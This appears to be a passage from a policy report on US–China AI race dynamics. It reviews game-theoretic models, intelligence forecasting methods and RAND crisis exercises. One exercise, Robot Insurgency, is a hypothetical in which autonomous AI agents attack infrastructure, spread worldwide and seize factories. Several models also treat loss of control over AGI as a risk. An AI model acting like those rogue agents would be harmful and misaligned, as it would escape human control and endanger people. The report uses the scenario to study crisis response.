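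If the rival keeps to the baseline pace, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from one half to 1 − x. That improvement is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the price is c. If the rival accelerates, the country has to bear c anyway, so accelerating too brings the same improvement at no extra cost. Accelerating is therefore the best choice whatever the rival does as long as:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

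Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2 (made-up numbers, not RAND's). The left-hand side is then 24, and the table shows what one country can expect if the shared cost is below or above 24.

| Shared cost and own choice | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| c = 10, keep to baseline | 60 | 26 |
| c = 10, accelerate | 74 | 50 |
| c = 40, keep to baseline | 60 | −4 |
| c = 40, accelerate | 44 | 20 |

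With c at 10, accelerating is better in both columns. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each at the baseline pace. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With c at 40, accelerating is better only if the rival does it too. This is a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable and the countries need to settle on restraint, which is better for both.

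Whether a government needs to anticipate its rival's choice depends on how high it thinks the shared cost is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a prisoner needs to know only his own payoffs to see that he should confess. Similarly, a government that thinks the shared cost is low should accelerate, whatever it learns about its rival. But if it thinks the cost is high, its best choice depends on what its rival will do, so it has to predict that first.

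### If AGI could arrive at any time

Governments can change pace during a race, so Abraham and colleagues also model one with many rounds. Each round has some chance of producing AGI, which ends the game. Until then, both countries earn smaller returns from ordinary progress in AI. They might agree to keep to the baseline pace, with the understanding that if either accelerates, both will do so permanently.

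An agreement like this can hold even when the single-round game is a prisoner's dilemma. In the example with c at 10 and no returns from ordinary progress, if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any round, keeping the agreement is worth 60 and breaking it is worth about 52, because the side that breaks it probably won't win before the other side responds. If the chance is 50 percent, breaking it is worth 62. The agreement fails once the chance passes about 42 percent.

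A round is in effect the time one government takes to notice that the other has sped up and respond. An agreement that held while AGI seemed ten years away could therefore collapse once AGI seemed months away, unless each side could detect cheating within days. The calculation is only a rough guide, because the chance of AGI in the model is the same in every round.

### Sabotage, decisive weapons and first strikes

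Root, also writing for RAND, gives the two countries the more aggressive option of sabotage. Sabotage is the dominant policy in the simplest version of his model, which is another one-round prisoner's dilemma.

A state might give up some of its own AI capability to damage a rival's because it cares about being ahead as well as about its own progress. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this with a formula in which a state's security is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, and the multiple is larger when the rivalry is stronger. Suppose the saboteur loses 1 unit of capability and the victim loses 3. Sabotage then makes the saboteur more secure if the multiple is above one third. If both states do it, each loses 4 units, and both end up less secure unless the multiple is 1 or more. At exactly 1, security depends only on the gap between the two states, which mutual sabotage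 doesn't change. How much a rival's leaders care about relative position is therefore one of the most useful things to know about them.

Root then makes the game more realistic by adding, in turn, "wonder weapons" (decisive arms that an AGI breakthrough might produce), repeated play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable.

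His result for repeated play seems to contradict Abraham and colleagues, who find that repetition can support restraint. The most likely explanation is the wonder weapons. A threat to retaliate later deters cheating only if the victim will still be able to carry it out, and a decisive weapon might prevent that. If so, the two RAND models lead to different advice because they rest on different assumptions about how complete a victory would be.

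In Root's model, cooperation becomes possible only at the last step, when he adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of AGI to others. He thinks these dangers could create the conditions for cooperating on nonproliferation. So in both RAND models, rivals can move toward restraint because they fear a shared disaster.

### Does fear of disaster slow a race?

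Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of a shared catastrophe doesn't deter states from deploying AGI once the race is under way. In the model, the first state to deploy AGI takes almost all the benefits, while a misaligned AGI ruins both states regardless of which one built it. A state deciding whether to deploy compares going first with letting its rival go first. The expected loss from ruin is the same either way, so it has no effect on the choice. Tan calls the result a "suicide region", in which states deploy AGI even though they expect a net loss.

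The same thing happens in the right-hand column of RAND's game. Against a rival that is accelerating, a country gains 24 by accelerating too, whether c is 10 or 40. The main disagreement is about whether both states can still choose to hold back. Tan compares leading only with following, so his model has no outcome in which neither side deploys, and his conclusion depends heavily on that assumption.

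Both models also assume that the careful state can't reduce the danger by winning. In RAND's game, both countries bear the whole of c if either accelerates, even if the careful one gets to AGI first. If they instead bore it only when the winner had accelerated, and the other numbers stayed the same, a country that put c above 120 would do best to keep to the baseline pace even against a racing rival, because it would prevent the disaster if it won.

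Tan's most useful idea for anticipating a rival is the "saviour premium". Suppose a government thinks it would have a 90 percent chance of keeping AGI under control and its rival only a 70 percent chance. It then has an extra reason to go first, equal to 20 percent of the harm that losing control would cause, and the more it fears that harm, the faster it should go. Both governments can believe this about each other at the same time. So evidence that Xi worries about losing control of AI doesn't by itself show that he would slow down. That also depends on whether he trusts Americans to keep control of what they build.

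### When one state is ahead

The RAND models treat the two countries as equals, but the United States was well ahead in late 2026. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a follower who must each decide whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. In the model, if a state that raced wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. The key quantity is how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be, as a multiple of how good a safe victory would be.

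Their formulas give quite different results for equal and unequal rivals. The figures below assume that the winner takes everything and that each state has a fairly good idea of who would win.

- If the states are level, both race when the multiple is below about 1.6, and both pause whatever the other does when it is above about 8.9. In between, each pauses only if it expects the other to.
- If the leader would win nine times in ten when both made the same choice, it pauses even against a racing follower once the multiple reaches about 1. The follower races against a pausing leader until the multiple reaches about 3.7, because doing so raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent.

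So if both governments put the multiple at 2, the leader pauses while the follower races. Even if an American president told Beijing his fears about AI and found that Xi had exactly the same fears, he could not conclude that China would pause when the United States did.

The model probably overstates how willing a leading state would be to pause. In the model, a state that pauses can still win, so a "moratorium" by both sides ends with one of them safely building superintelligence. This is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban. A state that is almost sure to win a slow race gives up little by slowing down, but under a real ban it would give up the chance to build superintelligence.

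Roussel and colleagues accept that states act on the risk they perceive, not the actual risk, and they argue that the perceived risk is rising. Their evidence includes open letters, American opinion polls and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Little of their other evidence is about what China's leaders think.

### What a wrong guess would cost

Suppose that American leaders put the shared cost in RAND's game at 40 and assume that China's leaders do too. They should then keep to the baseline pace and try to convince Beijing that they will stay there, in the hope of getting 60. But if China's leaders actually put the cost at 10, they will accelerate whatever the United States does. Using the American estimate of the cost, the United States then gets −4 by keeping to the baseline pace and would get 20 by accelerating, so changing this one number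 in China's payoffs reverses the advice. A race can therefore start when only one government puts the cost this low, as long as the other knows it.

The opposite mistake also leaves both countries worse off. American leaders might think China puts the cost at 10 when it puts it at 40. They would accelerate because they expected China to, and China would accelerate in response. Each country would get 20 instead of the 60 it could have had, and China's response would seem to confirm the Americans' belief.

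Cold War governments may have made this second mistake. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, compared survey answers from the US Senate with those of people standing in for the Soviet elite. He concluded that the superpowers were in a "perceptual dilemma", in which each had a different and mistaken view of the payoffs. According to *The Nuclear Arms Race* (Plous, 1993), both sides liked mutual arms cuts best and most feared disarming alone, but each thought the other most wanted to arm alone.

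This evidence is suggestive at best, because the stand-ins were not Soviet leaders and politicians who answer a survey have reason to say they favor disarmament. Plous also accepts that the ordinary prisoner's dilemma fits much of the Cold War. But his remedy, a clear series of disarmament steps with a time limit, makes sense whenever a government is unsure which game it is playing. If the rival takes similar steps, it probably wasn't determined to race, and if it doesn't, the time limit keeps the loss small.

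Even when both governments fear disaster, each needs some confidence in the other. With c at 40, the United States does better at the baseline pace only if it thinks there is more than a 60 percent chance (24 divided by 40) that China will keep to it too. A government that put c at 80 would need to think the chance was more than 30 percent. The size of the perceived risk therefore matters even after it passes RAND's threshold.

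*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that threshold as a probability. If leaders think losing control of AI would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, they should prefer a mutual pause to racing alone once they put the chance of losing control above 10 percent. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both given figures at least that high. The post concludes that a treaty is possible in principle and that verification is the hard part. But neither Amodei nor Musk decides policy for the United States or China.

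### What the models tell an analyst to look for

Each symbol in RAND's model stands for a belief that an analyst could look for. If a rival's leaders think, as Hu Xiaofeng did, that a lead in AI could be permanent, the gap between A and B is large and they are more likely to race. If they think careful work would slow them only a little, x is close to one half and they have less reason to cut corners. If they think AGI is near, they have less reason to keep an agreement.

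China's apparent preference for following close behind would change the game more than any of these. A state that would rather adopt AGI than pay to invent it prefers B to A. In RAND's game, it then keeps to the baseline pace even if its rival accelerates, so only one country races. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out a possible second-mover advantage, unequal payoffs, and countries that interpret the same information differently, but these look like the main questions for the United States and China.

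The model also omits the possibility that the benefits and dangers of AGI may grow together. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, a race for it would raise the risk of a great-power war, because rivals would have more to fear. In RAND's terms, anyone who raises A to justify racing should also raise c. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the rivals face a problem of trust, not a prisoner's dilemma.

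Nobody can measure these quantities, and the models contain no information about what a particular leader believes. Researchers usually rely on assumptions or surveys of AI experts instead. Roussel and colleagues based their 15 percent figure on such surveys, but an expert's estimate is a poor guide to what a president or a general secretary would risk.

The models also represent each country as one person with one set of preferences. RAND assumes that governments guide their companies' choices and can always speed up development by moving resources away from safety. This may be roughly true of Beijing in an emergency, but an American president who wanted to keep to a baseline pace would first have to make several competing companies slow down. Roussel and colleagues add that American leaders are also playing a separate game at home, in which the next election may matter more to them than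 the country's long-term interest. A Chinese analyst could estimate every payoff for "the United States" correctly and still make the wrong prediction, because the company that set the pace had different payoffs.

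## How do analysts judge a rival's intentions, and how accurate are they?

Analysts inside and outside government try to find out what a rival's leaders believe about AI, which game theory has to assume. Four of their methods are easiest to compare when applied to a single question, whether Beijing would sabotage an American project that it thought was close to AGI.

### Three models of one government

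In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison explained the Cuban missile crisis three times, using a different model of government each time. In the first, a government acts like one person who weighs costs and benefits. In the second, it acts through large organizations that mostly do what they have practiced. In the third, its actions result from bargaining between officials with different jobs and interests. Soviet crews built the missile sites in Cuba to the same layout they used at home and did little to hide them, which helped American analysts recognize the sites. The second model accounts for this behavior, which would be odd under the first.

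Under the first model, Beijing would sabotage the project only if delaying it were worth the risk of retaliation and the lost chance to copy American methods.

Analysts using the second model look at the Ministry of State Security and the army's Cyberspace Force, which would probably carry out the order. American agencies warned in February 2024 that Chinese state hackers had broken into the networks of energy, water and transport companies so that they could disrupt those networks in a crisis. China denies this. If the agencies are right, Xi would have people ready to carry out the sabotage. But Chinese spies might argue against it because they could lose their access to American laboratories.

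Under the third model, the answer depends on which officials take part in the decision. Chen Yixin, the security minister who warned that AI could endanger the Party, might favor acting, while officials responsible for economic growth might not.

Outsiders know too little about how these organizations work to forecast with the second or third model. Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, objected in 1972 that the third also understates a president's power, because a president picks his advisers and decides whom to listen to. This objection applies even more to Xi. The models are more useful for finding what an analyst has left out than for forecasting.

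### Leaders' stated beliefs

In the early 1950s Nathan Leites of RAND read the writings of Lenin and Stalin to reconstruct the rules Soviet leaders thought politics followed, which he called their operational code. In 1969 Alexander George turned the idea into ten questions that researchers can ask about any leader. They include whether the leader sees conflict as normal, how far he thinks he can control events, and how he judges risk and timing.

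In his published remarks on AI, Xi doesn't directly say whether he thinks an American lead would be permanent, whether he expects war with the United States anyway, or whether he thinks an attack would stay secret. Records of his private conversations would be much better evidence, but historians usually get such records decades later.

Analysts and leaders also tend to look at different evidence. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how British officials judged Nazi Germany and how American officials judged the Soviet Union. Leaders relied heavily on their personal impressions of their counterparts, while intelligence agencies relied on evidence of the adversary's military strength. An American president who has just met Xi might therefore trust him, while intelligence agencies tracking China's chips and hackers grow more worried about its intentions.

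### The analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a longtime CIA officer, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to counter the habit Jervis described of fitting new evidence to existing beliefs. After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons, a 2004 US law required such structured techniques in intelligence work.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) explains the procedure. The analyst lists the possible explanations in columns and the evidence in rows, then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). Only the negative ratings count toward the score, and the explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first. The ratings below are illustrative.

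| Evidence | Beijing would sabotage | Beijing would copy instead | Beijing has no settled plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Central plans stress applications and seldom mention AGI | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| A leading military scholar wrote that China might never catch up in AI if it fell behind | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| US agencies say Chinese hackers have prepared to disrupt American infrastructure | 2 | 0 | 0 |
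| Trump says he and Xi agreed on AI guardrails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score (negative ratings only) | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The analyst can delete the last row, because a government planning sabotage would have as much reason to talk as any other. "No settled plan" then ranks first, mainly because almost nothing could count against it. Adding up all the ratings would put copying first with 2 and give the other two 1 each. The first two rows also overlap, and merging them would tie sabotage with copying. The analyst decides whether to do any of this.

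Mandel and colleagues tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half of them, chosen at random, learned the method and used it. Each analyst had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him, such as his age and the languages he spoke. The untrained group was slightly more accurate.

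*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the same analysts' written work. Nine of the 25 ACH users picked the most likely tribe, as did eight of the 24 others whose answers could be scored. The ACH users paid more attention to which facts were informative. But only three of them took account of the sizes of the tribes, compared with 13 in the other group, and ACH has no step for doing so.

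This test had limits, but they give no reason to think that ACH works better on harder problems. Only five of the trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the inconsistent evidence, and many of the untrained ones drew a matrix without being told to, so the two groups differed less than their labels suggest. The puzzle also came with exact probabilities and no deception, whereas evidence about Xi's intentions comes without exact probabilities and may be deceptive. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that respected insiders persuaded agencies to adopt such techniques before anyone had properly tested them. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* found a remedy that worked much better. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to make them logically consistent, and then averaging across analysts, cut the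 error by 61 percent.

ACH leaves an audit trail, as the guide *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* points out, so anyone who disagrees with the table above can say which number is wrong. The experiment didn't measure this advantage.

### Signs that Beijing was preparing to act

Analysts who use the indicators and warning method work out what a rival would have to do before acting, list the signs that outsiders could observe, and raise the alarm when enough of them appear. A government may try to deceive analysts by faking these signs when it is bluffing or hiding them when it means to attack.

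| Possible sign of coming sabotage | Could Beijing fake it? | Could Beijing hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| State media call an American AI monopoly intolerable | Very easily | Yes, by saying nothing |
| Chinese researchers suddenly leave American laboratories | Yes, by recalling a few | Not easily, since employers would notice |
| Chinese companies hurry to stockpile chips and copy American models | Only at some expense | Partly, through intermediaries |
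| Chinese data centers add guards and cut outside connections | Only at some expense | Partly, since satellites can't see network changes |
| Hackers plant destructive code in American laboratories or power companies | Only by really breaking in | Yes, until somebody finds the code |

Each sign has an innocent, or at least less alarming, explanation. Any data center has had a reason to add protection since Iranian drones hit Amazon's in March 2026. Code planted for spying can look much like code planted for destruction until someone uses it. Analysts are quite likely to miss the last sign, which is the most revealing, although everyone would see the first, which is the least revealing.

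### A watchboard for Chinese AI

In *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), Hannas, Chang and colleagues describe a pilot "watchboard" they built to monitor Chinese AI from public sources. They worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. They wanted to know who in China was taking steps toward "general AI", meaning software that can work on its own in new situations, whether or not it matches human ability. They also wanted to prevent overreaction, because they feared that Americans who took Beijing's boasts literally would support a crash program and a needless arms race.

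The team started with a database of Chinese laboratories, scientists and the connections between them. It then listed indicators and turned them into Chinese and English keywords for software to look for in academic papers, news and websites. People who could read Chinese sorted the results, a job that language models could now share. Some indicators were obvious, such as larger budgets and concentrations of computing power. Less obvious ones included well-known researchers dropping out of sight and an increase in primate research, which might point to work on AI modeled on the brain.

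Hannas and colleagues report one success and one failure. Ten years after Xiamen University ended an AGI project in 2011, the team found that the university had a new AI institute and that its researchers had written 93 papers with the technology company Tencent. This was a limited success at best, because the search turned up no major AGI program there. The failure was in Wuhan, where the team noticed that a scientist had won a $10.2 million state grant for mapping the brain, when similar grants averaged less than $120,000, but dismissed the grant as an outlier. The team also missed the opening of a large AI computing center there in May 2021.

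Like most such systems, the watchboard tracks ability. It could show that a Chinese laboratory had more chips, but not what Xi would do if an American laboratory pulled ahead. It also depends on its designers' guesses about where progress will come from. Two of the three fields it covered were AI modeled on the brain and devices that connect brains to computers. Some of China's best-known language models have since come from DeepSeek and Moonshot, which were founded a year after the report.

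China does far more of this kind of monitoring. According to Hannas and colleagues, it has followed foreign science through open sources since 1958, focusing on the United States, with a staff of about 100,000. So Beijing may be better placed to judge how close an American laboratory is to AGI than Washington is to judge a Chinese one.

### How often are analysts right?

Most intelligence organizations don't know how accurate their forecasts are because they don't check them against outcomes, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). A Canadian unit covering the Middle East and Africa was an exception. Its head, Alan Barnes, had his analysts attach numerical probabilities to the forecasts in their internal drafts. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would "make a strategic decision to launch an offensive war"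 within six months.

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 of these forecasts, which 15 analysts made between 2005 and 2011. Two experts from outside the unit checked what had happened. In 94 percent of cases, the analysts had given events that happened a probability above 50 percent, or events that didn't happen a probability below 50 percent. They erred mainly by being underconfident, especially on hard or important questions. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, also found that the forecasts in a set of American intelligence products were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that events the analysts called more likely happened more often.

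Tetlock and Mellers (2014) warned in *Judging political judgment* against reading too much into the Canadian result. Almost all the forecasts covered events less than a year ahead, and the analysts were both right and nearly certain more than half the time, so many of the questions may have been easy. Mandel and Barnes replied in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* that a set of about 2,000 forecasts did not support the idea that easy topics explained the good scores.

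Tetlock and Mellers's other objection, that forecasters can score well on average and still miss the events that matter most, is harder to answer. Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The Canadians scored 0.074. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a Chinese attack at 1 percent every month for ten years, and China attacks in one of those months. The analyst's score is about 0.008, far better than the Canadians', despite having given the attack only a 1 percent chance in the month it happened.

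The Canadian study also left out conditional forecasts, of the form "if X happens, Y is likely", which made up 15 percent of the unit's judgments. A forecast of what Beijing would do if it thought an American project was close to AGI would be conditional, so even an excellent score on the unit's other judgments is little evidence that analysts could get it right.

Officials do much worse when they answer without preparation. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements they rated 90 percent likely to be true were true only 58 percent of the time, and respondents were especially prone to believe false statements. Two minutes of training made them significantly less overconfident. The Canadians probably did better because they had time, knew their subject and had to defend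 their forecasts to a manager. In a sudden crisis over AI, a president's advisers might judge more like Friedman's officials.

### Forecasting tournaments

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a tournament to find better ways of forecasting world events. Competing teams gave probabilities for hundreds of precisely worded questions with deadlines. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers, gave some of them an hour's training, grouped the best together and combined their forecasts statistically. It beat the official control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

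The project also did better than the intelligence agencies' internal prediction market, where employees with access to secrets bet points on what would happen. Over 139 questions in 2013 and 2014, the project's forecasts were 34.7 percent more accurate, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of it. They caution that this compares a statistical blend of many people's opinions with a market. It doesn't show that any volunteer was better than any analyst.

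The market in turn did better than the agencies' written reports. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and asked experienced analysts what probability each report implied. The market's figures were closer to the truth by 11 percentage points on average. Some of the gap may come from the analysts, whose own opinions could have affected how they interpreted the reports. They had to interpret them because the reports used words instead of numbers. Zeckhauser and his co-authors (2017) analyzed 888,328 forecasts and found that replacing numbers with common verbal expressions consistently made forecasts less accurate.

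### Forecasting who would build the bomb

A decision to build nuclear weapons resembles a decision to sabotage an AI project more than most tournament questions do, because it is rare, secret and made by only a few leaders. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) scored 199 American judgments from 1957 to 1966 about whether other countries intended to get the bomb. Close to 80 percent were right, but accuracy rose from 39 percent in 1957 to 92 percent in 1960, according to the paper's online appendix. Most of the early mistakes were false alarms. In 1957 and 1958, the analysts were completely certain 14 times and were wrong in eight of those cases.

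Miller concludes that Sherman Kent's analysts learned from their failures. They judged more than 30 countries, many repeatedly, and could see where they had gone wrong. Analysts of AI have only a few rivals to study, and those rivals may face the decision once or never. Some nuclear decisions were also unknowable at the time. The appendix quotes the historian Jeffrey Richelson, who called India's choice a question that "no one, not even the Indian government itself, could answer".

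Expertise may still help with slow-moving dangers. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues list several flaws in the study, including small samples. They also note that people tend to underestimate how quickly risk adds up. If the chance of sabotage were 5 percent every year, it would be about 23 percent over five years, but a leader told each year that sabotage was "unlikely" might not notice the higher cumulative risk.

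### Forecasts of conflict over AI

Several prominent forecasts about conflict over AI are too vague to score for accuracy. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would sabotage any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, but they don't say how likely this is or when it would happen. RAND's study of preventive attack calls war unlikely, which could mean a 2 percent chance or a 30 percent chance.

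In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, China steals an American company's best model in early 2027, and the US president responds by authorizing cyberattacks on China's leading AI project. The usual question is whether China would sabotage an American project, and here the United States is the saboteur. The date is now close enough that the prediction can soon be checked. But the scenario describes only one of many possible paths, so whether a detail comes true would be only weak evidence about the general warning.

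### Does the record carry over?

None of these studies shows that analysts could predict whether Beijing would sabotage an American project. Tournament forecasters answer hundreds of questions and learn within months how they did, but sabotage might happen only once, and outsiders might not recognize it. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, was damaging Iranian centrifuges before researchers identified it in 2010. If China did something similar to an American data center, an analyst who had predicted it might look wrong for years. Prediction is also difficult because Xi himself may not know what he would do.

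Analysts can reply that even if they can't predict the decision, they can say that sabotage would tempt Beijing most if its leaders believed that the American project was about to succeed, that the American lead would last, that China couldn't copy the result, and that the attack would stay secret or at least limited. The condition about copying doesn't hold now, because Chinese companies are still copying American methods.

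China has been behind the United States in AI for years and, as far as anyone outside the two governments knows, has not sabotaged an American AI laboratory, so falling behind isn't enough to make it attack. But if the American warnings about Chinese hackers are accurate, it may well have the means.

Some of the conditions for sabotage would make good tournament questions, such as whether Beijing will order Chinese companies to stop releasing their models openly before a given date. Stastny and Lehner show how to turn vague passages from intelligence reports into questions like this. In their made-up example, a warning of "widespread internal violence" becomes a question about whether clashes between two groups will kill at least 100 people within a week. Forecasters could build a track record on the conditions even if they never get one on the decision to sabotage.

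Analysts would have to be careful about combining the answers, because the four conditions aren't independent. A single alarming briefing could convince Xi that the Americans were nearly there, would stay ahead and would share nothing. If each condition had an even chance of being met, multiplying them would put the chance of all four at about 6 percent, but the real chance could be several times higher.

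## What have exercises about AI crises found?

Exercises let researchers watch people face decisions that no government has yet had to make. Organizers might tell experienced people that a Chinese AGI project exists, give them an hour or two, and write down what they recommend, whereas a forecaster might estimate the chance that a president would use force against the project. RAND runs the best-documented series. Other researchers have built games in which teams compete to develop AI, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, has run a small randomized experiment. In most of these exercises, everyone plays the same government, and the organizers script its rival's moves.

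### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND's researchers expect Washington to deal with AGI mainly by reacting to crises rather than by making policy in advance, so they run exercises that simulate such crises. *Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, which RAND adapted from one of its older methods. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation. They often play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's.

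Each exercise has two turns. An expert briefs the players on a crisis, and they discuss what they want to achieve and what the president should do. Then the crisis gets worse or takes an unexpected direction, and they respond again and look back at their first decisions. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND's analysts go through the notes to find the judgments the players' advice depended on and the tools and plans the players wished they had.

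By October 2025, the team had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours, according to RAND's Rich Girven. At two hours per exercise, that is about 13 players each. RAND has since run hundreds of these games, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

### Two Moonshots

The Two Moonshots scenario is the closest to the situation this report began with, in which a president hears that a Chinese laboratory is near AGI. RAND ran it six times. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company that has crossed a performance threshold it claims amounts to AGI asks the government for direct support.

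Both turns require the players to judge a technical claim they can't easily check. In the first, they decide whether $200 billion could buy AGI in a year. In the second, the claim comes from a company that wants something from the government, as Sam Altman did when he warned intelligence officials about China in 2017. Players debated what was holding the American companies back. Many favored more investment and looser energy regulation, and some ideas involved giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

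The players also argued about what the United States would lose if China got to AGI first. According to Predd and colleagues, the players' answers shaped much of their advice. Those who thought that AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favored a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. What players thought the first mover would gain also affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

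Players disagreed about the main danger too. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. They divided much as RAND's model of the race would predict, according to how they weighed the benefit of being first against the risk of a shared disaster.

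This is evidence that beliefs about first-mover advantage are correlated with aggressive advice, but not that the beliefs cause the advice. RAND didn't assign beliefs to players, so someone who already favored a tough policy toward China might have adopted the belief that best justified it. "Aggressive" also covers a wide range of actions here, and a player who wanted to counter China's progress was not necessarily proposing a military strike.

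The scenario takes China's decision as given. There is little public evidence that Beijing has such a program, though the sum is not outlandish, since it is less than half of what the companies behind Stargate said they would spend on American data centers. The exercise therefore explores how Americans might react to a Chinese race for AGI. It doesn't show whether China would start one or how Beijing would respond to the American reaction. If the United States accelerated, China's leaders might spend more, try to steal the American company's model or propose talks, and each would call for different advice in the next turn.

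### Robot Insurgency

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, the players don't know at first who their opponent is. A cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world. A week later, in the second turn, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own, rather than any government, launched it. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking over factories, and nobody knows why.

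RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with 50 players in all. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in one run were officials, while 11 of the 12 in another were analysts.

In every run, the players spent part of the first turn trying to work out who was behind the attack, because their advice depended on the answer.

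| Suspected attacker | Response the players favored | What they wanted from China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to head off Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Nothing, since China would be the enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | To join the coalition |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it from spreading | Rapid, close cooperation |

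The players saw that they couldn't do all of this at once, because the United States could hardly mobilize against China near Taiwan while asking for its help in shutting down networks. They found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. But these steps would not settle the president's main question of whether to treat China as an enemy or a partner.

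A group that wrongly blamed China in the first turn and persuaded the president to mobilize would have spent a week preparing to fight the government whose help it then needed. Players in all four runs thought it would be useful to set up a back channel to Beijing, before any crisis, for dealing with a rogue AI.

Chinese leaders in this situation would also have to work out who was behind the attacks. If the attacks were worldwide, the leaders might well suspect the United States, and American forces moving toward Taiwan would seem to confirm that suspicion. Nobody in the exercise played the Chinese leaders, so RAND couldn't see whether they would have wrongly blamed the United States.

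Players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward a more aggressive response. They worried that China or another state might take advantage of the chaos, and asked for ways to deter this. In the second turn, they looked for ways to attack the rogue AI, from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. The most powerful of these weapons would be nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which another nuclear power could easily mistake for the start of a war.

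Robot Insurgency also complicates the argument that sabotage is tempting because an attacker can hide its involvement. Even if the attacker stays hidden, the victim may blame or retaliate against a country that wasn't involved. If China had been caught spying on American power companies the month before, for example, it might have found it very hard to convince Washington that it was innocent.

### Cyber Surprise and the European exercises

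In May 2026, RAND held a retreat at Sunnylands, an estate in California, where people who might have to manage a real crisis took part in a "cyber surprise" exercise as part of a program on AI and cybersecurity. They included senior national security officials from six federal agencies, senior congressional staff from both parties, researchers and leaders of several advanced AI companies. It matters that officials and company leaders took part together, because neither group could handle such a crisis alone. Players in Two Moonshots had already wanted a clearer arrangement for working with the companies, and those in Robot Insurgency pointed out that most AI experts work in the private sector.

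Another of RAND's scenarios, Viral Uplift, deals with biological threats and is less about rival governments. It still led to calls for more intelligence and counterintelligence, and for better monitoring of outbreaks and the spread of dangerous capabilities. Players wanted better information in all three published scenarios. In Two Moonshots, they wanted to know quickly whether an AGI lead would last, and in Robot Insurgency, who had attacked them.

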